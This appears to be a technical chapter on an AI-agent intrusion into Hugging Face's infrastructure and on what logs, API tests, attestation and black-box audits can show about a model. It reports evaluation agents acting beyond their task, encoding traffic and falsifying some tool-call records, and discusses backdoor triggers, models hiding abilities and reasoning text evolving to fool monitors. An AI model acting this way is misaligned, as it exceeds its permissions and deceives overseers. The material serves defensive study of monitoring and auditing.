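Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security alerts. In its disclosure of July 16, the company says that correlating those signals revealed the intrusion. It published a technical timeline later that month. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a secondary account, is less favourable. It reports that several layers of monitoring, including the system that collects security logs, had produced signals, but nobody put them together or raised the alerts' severity in time.

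Both accounts can be true if the correlation worked but came late. According to the timeline, as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure, from Saturday, July 11, to Monday, July 13. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that serious signals did not always reach someone that quickly before.

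SANS's *SEC536*, a course description from a security training organisation, explains that the agents' early probing produced low-confidence alerts, each below the threshold for escalation. Together, such alerts can be strong evidence. Suppose a certain kind of probe is ten times as common in harmful sessions as in harmless ones, and the odds of harm start at 1 to 100,000. One probe raises the odds to 1 to 10,000, which nobody would investigate. Five independent probes raise them to an even chance.

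This works only if the monitoring system can link the five probes. The agents acted from many short-lived sandboxes, so a system that counted alerts separately for each machine would have recorded one or two probes on each and never added them up. The probes must also be independent, unlike five alerts set off by one badly configured program.

SANS recommends decoys, such as fake credentials that no legitimate program has a reason to use. Decoys almost completely avoid the precision problem, because their alerts have very few harmless causes. OpenAI is also adding tripwires of this kind to its research systems.

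### What the 17,000 events were

Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on a sandbox that the agents had used, according to the timeline passage reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). They grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters and matched them with Hugging Face's own records. These were logged actions, not alerts waiting for an analyst. Hugging Face's monitors could not have recorded all of them at the time, because the actions began on July 9, before the agents had entered the company's production systems.

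The activity grew from 1,135 actions on July 10 to 7,677 on Saturday, July 11, according to noze. Saturday's total averages about five actions a minute over the whole day. At one minute per action, a person would have needed 128 hours to read them all.

Hugging Face says that language models did the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. The models reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from false trails. Some of the material was misleading. SANS mentions long passages of the agents' own text and test code that looked like malicious software. The agents had also encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered. The evidence was in the logs, but a rule that matched readable passwords would have missed most of it.

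Security companies have since argued that existing tools could have detected the intrusion. Elastic matches each stage of the attack to rules it already sells, which it says are designed to detect this type of behaviour. That may well be correct, but Elastic wrote its comparison after Hugging Face had described the attack, and the comparison addresses only detection. Hugging Face already had signals, and another rule would have helped only if its alerts had ranked higher than the ones nobody escalated.

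### The claim about monitoring reasoning text

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used language models to monitor the reasoning text of many of its systems, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

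The agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, including that it was outside their task. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a similar case, an evaluation in which an agent's reasoning text contained its plan to cheat by skipping tests. Text like this can show that an agent knows it is exceeding its instructions, which a record of network connections cannot.

But OpenAI made the claim after the event, and the test favoured the monitor because the company had used what it learned from the investigation to make it better at finding this kind of behaviour. The claim is also about the system OpenAI was running in late August, and the version available in early July might have done worse. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts gives a false-alarm rate, so it isn't clear how many other pages the security team would have received that week. Checking OpenAI's report was outside the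 scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues.

A monitor that reads transcripts also depends on their accuracy. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

An earlier page would not necessarily have changed the outcome. The June 27 alert also reached staff in time, but the evaluation continued because nobody thought they were required to stop it. OpenAI now has a rule that addresses this problem more directly: for the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On July 19, this rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents began reading the stored secrets at 14:43.

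Whether staff can follow the rule depends on the monitor's precision. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a million harmless runs would trigger 1,000 pages, which would take 500 hours to check at 30 minutes each. OpenAI could apply the rule to fewer alerts, but then it would again rely on the ranking to put the right ones at the top. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

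## Checking which model answers behind an API

In the invoice example, the trace and the gateway's log both give the model as example-model-2026-08-14, but both took that name from the provider's response. The provider could have changed any of these without changing the name:

- **The weights**, for example by serving a newer or smaller model.
- **The numerical precision.** Storing each weight in fewer bits, known as quantization, saves memory. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.
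- **The system prompt**, the standing instructions that a service places before the customer's text.
- **The routing**, which decides which server or model receives a request.

### Substitution, silent updates and ordinary randomness

In a substitution, the API serves a different model from the one it advertises, usually because the substitute is cheaper to run. In a silent update, the provider changes the service without telling its customers, perhaps for a good reason such as a safety fix. Bugs can also change the service without customers being told. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's responses. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody detected them for weeks.

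Answers also vary when nothing has changed, because the server picks tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. At temperature zero it always picks the likeliest token, but answers can still differ because rounding in the computation depends on the hardware and on the other requests in the same batch. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several APIs and to their own copies of the same models, with random sampling switched off. The two sets of outputs never matched exactly.

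One unexpected answer is no evidence of a substitution. A test has to compare many answers and check whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Even then, it can't distinguish a substitution from a silent update, because the difference depends on what the provider promised.

### Comparing two samples of answers

The basic test sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy, meaning a copy of the model that the tester trusts. It then measures the distance between the two sets of answers. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

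`MMD² = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] − 2E[k(x,y)]`

Here x and x' are two answers from the reference copy, and y and y' are two answers from the API. The function k, called a kernel, scores how similar two answers are, and E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms measure how similar each source's answers are to one another, and the last term measures how similar answers are across the two sources. If the sources behave identically, the terms cancel and the result is zero.

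Suppose the prompt is "Name a colour, red or blue", and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. Out of ten answers each, the reference copy gives "blue" 8 times and the API gives it 3 times:

- Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- Two API answers match with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58.
- A reference answer matches an API answer with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38.
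- MMD² = 0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.50.

The tester uses a permutation test to check whether chance could explain a value of 0.50. If both sources are the same model, it makes no difference which source an answer came from. The tester therefore mixes all 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, recalculates MMD² and repeats this many times. In this example, 7.0% of all possible splits give 0.50 or more. This share, the p-value, is above the usual 5% threshold, so the tester can't conclude that the models differ. With 20 answers from each source in the same proportions, the p-value would be 0.4%, and the tester would flag the API.

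Exact matches are rare in longer answers, so Gao, Liang and Guestrin (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024) used a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. "Two invoices are overdue" and "Two payments are overdue" match in three positions. The kernel is crude because adding "The" to the start of one sentence would remove every match, but it needed fewer samples than the alternatives they tried.

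### What the text tests found

Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages by up to 50 tokens, and drew an average of ten answers per passage. Their test's median power, or how often it detects a real difference, was 77.4% across several quantized versions and one with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit precision.

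They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (API addresses that each serve one model) from nine companies in the summer of 2024. The companies said that each endpoint served one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The sample answers suggest only that Perplexity's text was less varied than it should have been, which a lower temperature could cause without any substitution of the model. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

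Cai and colleagues got worse results from the same test. On smaller models, its power to detect quantization stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate at which it flags identical models. It did better on larger models, but its power fell back to about 5% when only 20% of the answers came from the quantized version. They also trained classifiers to recognise quantized models by their writing, and these were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. Asking the model for its name was no more reliable, because a system prompt can tell it to give a different name.

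A failed test is still useful evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) ran Gao's test on three shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. At one of them, the answers from both "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that a pass does not prove faithful service, since the test covers only the sampled answers.

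### Tests on token probabilities

Small changes are much easier to detect when an API returns token probabilities. Suppose the reference copy begins its answer with "Yes" with probability 0.55 and the API does so with probability 0.50. A tester who sees only the text would need about 1,560 answers from each to detect this difference four times out of five. A single response that includes the probability shows the difference directly, apart from small fluctuations.

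Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, dealt with the fluctuations by averaging. Their method sends the prompt "x" several times, requests one token in return, and averages the log-probability of each candidate token. It compares these averages with earlier ones and uses a permutation test to decide. They tried it on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models:

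| Test | Chance of scoring a changed model above an unchanged one | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Gao's test on text | 67.0% | $146 |

The main weakness of checking a model by its token probabilities is limited access. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. Comparing them with those of a reference copy also requires the model's weights, which nobody outside the provider has for a closed model.

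### Split traffic and honest differences

A provider can save money by sending only a tenth of requests to a cheaper model, and most of its answers will still come from the model it advertises. A test strict enough to catch this substitution may also flag honest providers, because they choose different temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, separate the two cases by their effect on individual answers. A different temperature makes all the answers a little more or less surprising, while partial substitution adds a few that are very surprising. The method works as follows:

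1. The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts to the API and collects the answers.
2. The tester runs a local copy of the advertised model over each answer and calculates how improbable its tokens were.
3. A program finds the temperature at which the answers as a whole look normal.
4. At that temperature, the program gives each answer a score, `z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation`, and counts the scores above 3.
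5. The tester flags the API if the count exceeds what the genuine model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

In one set-up, the threshold was 7 of 200 answers. If another model supplied 10% of the answers, or about 20, the test would detect the substitution if enough of those were unusual for the advertised model.

The researchers found false alarm rates of no more than 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. They measured detection on their own mixtures. With 10% of the traffic replaced, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and set-up, while their versions of two older tests, including Gao's, detected nothing in the main short-answer comparisons. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one long-answer version of that case, power never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the traffic replaced.

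A pass is therefore weak evidence when power is low. Suppose one provider in ten substitutes 10% of its answers, and a test has 33% power, as this one did against the previous release with short answers. A pass would lower the chance that a given provider is doing this from 10% to about 7%. With short answers, the test also usually passed endpoints that served heavily quantized weights. One honest endpoint that added its own system prompt failed in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

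Customers of a closed model can't run a local copy, but they can use the developer's official API as the reference. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used official APIs this way for most of 16 current models. They asked each model to pick from short lists of items such as letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which items they pick most often. Five prompts with 50 answers each were enough to distinguish nearly all pairs of models, and each audit cost less than five cents.

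Their method can also estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute. When half the requests went to the substitute, the typical error was 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and 3 points with 200. These figures come from simulations that resampled stored answers, and they assume that the service routes every request at random. The test is also sensitive to settings. DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of the audits when the researchers told it to answer in a certain style or format, even though the model was the same. A buyer who got such a result would know that something differed, but would not yet have grounds to accuse the reseller of fraud.

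All these tests assume that the provider treats test prompts like any other prompts. A provider that recognises them can answer them with the advertised model and use a cheaper one for the rest of its traffic. Five fixed questions repeated 250 times are easier to recognise than 200 ordinary ones. The invoice company could lower the risk by taking test prompts from its own past traffic and sending them through its usual account at normal times. It still couldn't rule out special treatment, and the result would apply only to the period of the test.

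### When the only reference is the past

A company without a reference copy of the model can compare an API's current answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a way to do this that uses few tokens and needs only the text of the answers. The method looks for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer. At temperature zero, the model answers these prompts sometimes with one token and sometimes with the other, and even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie.

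To find such prompts, the researchers sent very short inputs three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. They recorded 50 answers per prompt as a baseline and later checked five prompts with three samples each. If the ties were perfectly even, an unchanged model would give the same token three times 25% of the time on one prompt, and about 0.1% of the time on all five (0.25⁵).

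They monitored 53 commercial endpoints in this way for 23 days and found lasting changes at 8. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion. The other seven are unconfirmed and could be anything from new weights to new hardware. The method also can't show that the provider was serving the right model when the baseline began.

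Frequent tests need a stricter standard than a single test. An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. The researchers counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least as long.

### A changed model or changed traffic

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in how a system behaves. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about the level of guessing, while the older GPT-3.5 improved. GPT-4's accuracy fell partly because the June version was less likely to follow prompts to reason step by step. The lower score therefore shows a change in behaviour, but not necessarily a loss of mathematical ability.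 *ChatLog* (2023) repeated its questions to ChatGPT daily and monthly, which narrows down when a change happened.

Because both studies kept the questions fixed, a change in the users' questions couldn't explain the results. An operator who only watches live traffic doesn't have that assurance. Suppose the invoice assistant's failure rate rises from 1.9% in September to 4.6% in October. Two quite different causes could produce the same figures:

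| | Simple look-ups | Month-end reports | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 1% fail (90% of questions) | 10% fail (10% of questions) | 1.9% |
| October, if users ask for more reports | 1% fail (60% of questions) | 10% fail (40% of questions) | 4.6% |
| October, if the model has changed | 3% fail (90% of questions) | 19% fail (10% of questions) | 4.6% |

Splitting the failures by type of question helps, but questions within a type can also get harder, so replaying old prompts is more reliable. The company sends 500 randomly chosen September prompts to the API again in October. It should expect about 10 failures if only the traffic has changed, and about 23 if the model has changed.

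The replay has to use September's instructions, tool descriptions, settings and tool results, because otherwise the company might blame the provider for the effects of its own software update. It also needs the old prompts, so a company that deletes prompts after a few weeks would have to set aside a small test set in advance, with customers' details removed.

### Remote attestation

Statistical tests infer the model from its answers. Remote attestation provides evidence about what a machine has loaded. It relies on the same protected hardware that hides a customer's data from a cloud provider in confidential computing. A typical check would work like this:

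1. The provider publishes the code of its inference server, together with hashes of the code and of the model's weights.
2. When the protected machine starts, the hardware records a hash of the software it loads. That software hashes the weights and adds the result to the record. The complete record is the measurement.
3. The customer sends a random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old report.
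4. The hardware signs a report with a key that its manufacturer has certified: `report = sign(measurement || random number || hash of the TLS key)`.
5. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurement with the published hashes, and confirms that its own TLS connection uses the key in the report. Otherwise a genuine machine could supply the report while another one answered the requests.

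Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a small Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 accelerator. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected server produced 943 tokens a second and the ordinary one 971, a loss of about 3%. With a single request, the loss was 15%. They didn't test a large model spread over several accelerators.

Attestation replaces trust in the provider's honesty with trust in the chip manufacturer, which has to design the chips properly and keep its signing keys safe, since anyone who obtained a key could sign false reports. Someone also has to read the published code and confirm that it produces the published hash. If that code can fetch a new system prompt or forward a request to another server, the hashes alone can't rule out that it did so. A customer can compute the hash of an open-weight model from a public copy, but for a closed model can confirm only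 that the weights match a hash the developer published.

Attestation also requires the provider's cooperation. Cai and colleagues consider it the strongest defence against substitution, but say the main obstacle is whether providers are willing to offer it. Customers of a provider that doesn't offer it have to rely on the tests above.

Verifying which model is running doesn't show that the model is safe. Weights that someone tampered with before the developer published their hash would pass every check. The attestation report also doesn't cover how the model responds to a planted instruction or what the agent program does with its answers. If the invoice company had required attestation from its model provider, it would have known which weights generated the request for the nightly export, but the model could still have generated it.

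## What interface records cannot establish about a model

The invoice company's interface records (its traces, gateway logs, kernel events and audit logs) cover only what has already happened. Like attestation, they don't show what the model will do with next month's questions.

### The argument from unseen inputs

The argument has two premises:

1. Interface records contain only the inputs, outputs and actions that occurred.
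2. Two models can agree on all of these and still behave differently on an input that hasn't occurred yet.

So the records can't establish how a model will behave on such an input. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits more than one hypothesis.

Suppose the assistant has answered 10,000 questions without creating an export. Model A never creates one unless somebody asks. Model B is identical, except that it also creates one whenever a question mentions the annual audit, which no question has done so far. Both models would have left the same records. A better kernel recorder wouldn't help the company tell them apart, because the models haven't yet done anything different.

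The second premise is only that a model like B is possible. People have deliberately built such models by training in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs are unreliable at finding backdoors.

How well such a behaviour can hide depends on how rare its trigger is. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers models whose trigger appears in a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of real ones. On all other inputs they give the same outputs as a safe model. If ε is one in 100,000, a tester who draws 10,000 random inputs has a 90% chance of never meeting the trigger. Srivastava proves a lower limit on the tester's error:

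`expected error ≥ (δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m`

Here m is the number of test inputs, and L measures how much worse the model does on trigger inputs, from 0 to 1. If δ is 10% and L is 1, any estimate of the real failure rate will have an average error of at least 2.3 percentage points in the worst case.

If the triggers are scattered at random, 10,000 queries would find one at most 10% of the time, however the tester chooses the inputs. Srivastava also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone with a secret key could set off unsafe behaviour that no tester without the key could detect in a feasible time.

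These are worst-case results. Ordinary faults are usually easier to find, because nobody designed them to stay hidden.

### Whether unseen inputs matter

An operator could reasonably object that it doesn't need to know how the model responds to every possible text. The invoice company cares about the questions its finance staff ask, and its logs are a direct sample of those. This limits what Srivastava's result means for monitoring, because the lower bound on error applies to a tester with no access to real use, and an operator's live records provide that access.

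The objection works as long as the inputs stay the same, but they often change. The company may add a tool, open the assistant to the sales department or reach its first year-end. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included little snow and whose buyer lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Attackers are a harder case because they choose inputs for their effect, so how often an input appeared in the past is a poor guide to how often it will appear in the future.

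Rare cases can also account for most of the harm. Suppose each call saves the company €0.20 of staff time and each unwanted export costs it €50,000. The company then loses money on the assistant if more than one call in 250,000 leads to an unwanted export, although a user could work with the assistant for years without seeing a failure.

### How much 10,000 clean calls show

Suppose a model fails on each call with probability p, and the calls are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

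`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n`

Srivastava showed that finding a trigger of frequency ε with 95% probability takes about ln(20) / ε random queries. Since ln(20) is about 3, this gives the same formula.

| Calls without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
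| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

After 10,000 clean calls, the company can't rule out a failure rate that would produce 3,000 failures in its next 10 million calls. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. The assistant stops paying for itself if failures reach one in 250,000 calls, and the company would need about 750,000 clean calls to show that they are rarer than that.

### When the bound doesn't hold

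The calculation applies only if future calls are like past ones. Suppose none of the 10,000 calls included an invoice with a planted instruction, but 2% of later calls do, and the model follows half of those instructions. The failure rate is then 1%, or 100,000 failures in 10 million calls, about 33 times the bound. An unannounced model update causes a similar problem, because the clean calls are evidence about the previous version.

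Calls in one conversation are also rarely independent. If the 10,000 calls came from 500 conversations of 20 calls each, and the model misbehaves for whole conversations at a time, the company has only 500 independent observations. The bound becomes 3 / 500, or 0.6% of conversations. In 10 million calls, that would allow up to 3,000 bad conversations containing 60,000 calls.

Finally, the calculation assumes that every failure leaves a trace. If the assistant lists 40 of the 41 overdue invoices, the gateway logs a status of 200 and a normal-looking answer. When the records reveal only a share d of failures, the bound is:

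`p ≤ 3 / (n × d)`

If only one failure in ten is visible, 10,000 clean calls are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, compared with 0.03% if every failure is visible. As the visible share of failures approaches zero, a clean log becomes compatible with any failure rate.

Clean records are weaker still as evidence of what a model is *able* to do. A record of the assistant creating a CronJob shows that it can. If it has never written a working attack on another program, it may be unable to, may not have been asked, or may have held back. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes that tests of behaviour put a lower limit on a model's ability but no upper limit unless the model cooperates.

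In that paper's formal model, whether a model can hide an ability depends on the distinctions it can draw. A model that recognises every difference its evaluator recognises can answer exactly as a less able model would, but if it misses even one, exhaustive testing will reveal that. Giving the tested model more time or better prompts therefore doesn't raise the limit on what testing can establish, whereas using a more discerning evaluator can. A developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model is too weak to be dangerous must also assume that the model cooperated.

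### What providers keep behind the interface

The documentation of three large providers in late 2026 shows that even when a call did happen, much of the work stays on their servers, where a gateway cannot observe it.

**Reasoning.** No setting in Anthropic's API returns a model's original reasoning text. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that customers can get a summary written by a different model, and that the newer models omit the summary unless the customer asks for it. On several models, the API may refuse a request to include the reasoning in the answer. OpenAI doesn't return its models' original reasoning either, but it offers summaries on request.

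Both companies charge for the hidden tokens, so the usage figures roughly show how many there are. If an answer has 195 visible tokens and the bill is for 2,400, the model produced more than ten times as much text as the customer received. The customer can't tell from the bill whether the hidden text was arithmetic or a plan for the nightly export.

Hidden reasoning can also carry over from one call to the next. OpenAI returns it as an encrypted item that the customer sends back with later requests. The API removes this item in some cases, such as when the customer switches to another family of models. From GPT-6.2 on, the API also removes it when the customer has edited an earlier part of the conversation.

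This complicates the replay tests that help with attribution. Suppose the invoice company deletes a sentence from an old tool result to see whether that sentence caused a later action. The API may also drop the reasoning that followed the tool result, so the replay would differ from the original in two ways. OpenAI's responses can list these removals, and the company should log them.

**Tools on the provider's servers.** Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval, code execution and tool search on its own servers, and usually passes the results back to the model before the customer receives anything. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the response includes each call and its result, but the customer plays no part in running the tools. A result may arrive in a later response than its call, so an analyst has to match the two by ID. Newer versions of the web tools run additional code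 to filter search results, but customers can switch this filtering off.

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes two features that move more activity out of the customer's network. The API can connect to remote MCP servers without a client on the customer's side, and one model can consult a more capable one while writing an answer. Such an MCP call starts at Anthropic, so the customer's gateway would log the response that mentions the call but not the call itself.

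**Context management.** When a conversation gets long, the provider can shorten what the model receives. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes a summary on the server to replace older turns. OpenAI offers a similar function that returns an encrypted item people aren't meant to read. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes one too. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes another option, in which the server clears old tool results by rule. By default, clearing starts when a prompt exceeds 100,000 input tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses.

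A gateway's log therefore records the prompt the customer sent, which may contain more than the model received. If an investigator finds a planted instruction in the log, the server may have removed it before the model produced the suspicious answer. Anthropic's API response lists the edits the server applied, and without that list the investigator could blame the answer on text the model never received.

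A provider could close most of these gaps by returning more information, and a company that hosts its own model can record all of the missing information itself. The problem of unseen inputs is different because no provider can supply records of calls that haven't happened.

### The 2024 argument for access to the inside

In early 2024, outside auditors of leading commercial models mostly had black-box access, as far as the public knew. They could send inputs and read outputs. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this wasn't enough. Their case runs roughly as follows:

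1. Governments and companies want audits to assess risks and explain decisions, including failures that nobody has seen yet.
2. Queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can guarantee that there is none without further assumptions.
3. Auditors who can use the weights, activations and gradients find problems that queries miss.
4. Information about the training data, the methods and the developer's own tests shows auditors where to look.
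5. Developers can provide this access without letting the weights leave their servers.

They conclude that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, and that every audit should state what access the auditors had.

The claim about finite queries has held up best. It restates the argument from unseen inputs, and Srivastava's limits quantify it.

The claim that inside access finds more problems has good support, with some reservations. An attack program can use gradients to work out how to change an input to push the output in a chosen direction, which is much more efficient than guessing. Auditors who can fine-tune a model (train it a little further) can check whether a few harmful examples restore abilities the developer tried to remove. But Casper and colleagues note that prompts written by people were among the most effective attacks on language models. They also mention attacks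 that researchers developed on an open model and then used successfully against GPT-4 and Claude 2. Auditors without a model's weights can therefore sometimes get part of the benefit by developing attacks on an open model.

The paper's case for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, was more of a hope. Its example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model changes its answers to suit conservatives or liberals. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations which kind of user was writing, the auditor would have strong evidence that the model doesn't do this. In practice, an auditor can only report that the classifiers they tried failed. A better one might have succeeded, just as a clean log might have missed something. The paper acknowledges that these methods are imperfect and that analyzing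 large models thoroughly was still an open challenge.

For security, the paper suggests remote interfaces that run an auditor's code next to the weights, supervised rooms at the developer's offices, and confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. It also says nobody yet knew how to build a remote interface that was comprehensive, flexible and secure.

Some later evidence supports the general point that more access helps. For example, changed models are easier to detect from token probabilities than from text. But this does not show that access to activations would reveal a dangerous ability.

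### The case for the boundary

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also from 2024, argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. Black-box tests work with any model, whatever is inside it, and produce concrete evidence about the system under audit. The paper describes their results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is too strong, because it holds only for the inputs tested and only if the system treats auditors like everyone else. The two papers could still both be right, since this one calls black-box access a minimum and the other says that minimum isn't enough.

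The argument is stronger for monitoring than for auditing. If the invoice company replaces its model next month, the kernel recorder, the audit log and the gateway will keep working, while a detector trained on the old model's activations would probably need retraining. Interface records also show that the exported data left the company, which is what matters to the customers it belonged to.

Live records can also reveal a change quickly. If a trigger that never appeared in testing affects 1% of real calls, there is a 95% chance that at least one failure will happen within about 300 calls, and the records will contain it if it leaves a trace. Monitoring can then prevent many later failures, though not the first. Srivastava lists deployment monitoring among the safeguards needed because testing falls short.

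### Limits of reasoning text and internal measurements

Reasoning text is also output, so it has the same limits as other interface records. OpenAI's claim about the July intrusion suggests that it can be very useful when an agent writes openly about its plans. But Models A and B could have written identical reasoning for all 10,000 questions, in which case reading it would have told the company nothing more about the annual audit.

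The text also may not match the computation that led to the answer. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to reflect how the models reached them. For a customer of a closed model, the text is also another model's summary of the original. If the summary mentions a nightly export, that is a good reason to investigate, but an export it doesn't mention may have been left out of the original or dropped in the summary.

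*What Lies Beyond Perception* predicts that text developed under pressure from a monitor will come to replace some expressions with others that the monitor scores the same. If that is right, a developer who trains a model to score well on a monitor of its reasoning could end up with text that scores well but is less informative. The prediction still needs testing.

Measurements from inside the model have limits of their own. Srivastava calculates how many samples are enough to estimate a model's real failure rate with a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations:

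`samples = 18 / (γ² × error²) × ln(12 / η)`

The quality of the probe, γ, is its accuracy on trigger inputs plus its accuracy on other inputs, minus 1. To give an estimate within one percentage point, with a 5% chance of missing that target (η = 0.05), a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input (γ = 0.8) needs about 1.5 million samples. One that is right 60% of the time (γ = 0.2) needs about 25 million, and one that only guesses is useless however many samples it gets.

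The comparison with black-box testing also isn't quite fair, since Srivastava lets the auditor with a probe, but not the black-box tester, use samples from real deployment. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from better data. Someone also has to know what to train the probe on, which is difficult when the trigger is unknown.

Another test that requires access to the weights is to add small random changes to them. *What Lies Beyond Perception* predicts that a model hiding an ability should then return to the answers it would have given without hiding it. Even if this prediction proves correct, customers of a closed model couldn't run the test themselves.

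### Questions an operator might ask

The table assumes that the operator has switched on the optional logging described in earlier sections.

| Question | Can interface records answer it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent program start this command? | Yes | The kernel recorder stores the process and its arguments, unless events were lost or the pod has its own kernel |
| Did the cluster accept the request for a CronJob? | Yes | The audit log has the request, the account and the status |
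| Which outside services did the system contact? | Partly | Network records cover the operator's machines but not tools that run at the provider |
| What text did the model receive? | Partly | The gateway has what the customer sent; the provider may have shortened it or added hidden reasoning |
| Which response led to this action? | Partly | Names, timing and process ancestry usually narrow it down, but several responses can fit |
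| Is the provider serving the advertised model? | Partly | Statistical tests catch some substitutions and miss others |
| How often does the system fail on its current traffic? | Partly | The 3/n bound applies if calls are independent and failures leave a trace |
| Which part of the prompt caused the request? | Partly | Repeated replays can point to a likely cause |
| What computation inside the model produced the request? | No | Reasoning text is output, and often only a summary of it |
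| Does the model lack a dangerous ability? | No | Records can show that it has the ability, but not that it doesn't |
| How will the model respond to a kind of input it hasn't received yet? | No | Models with identical records can differ on it |
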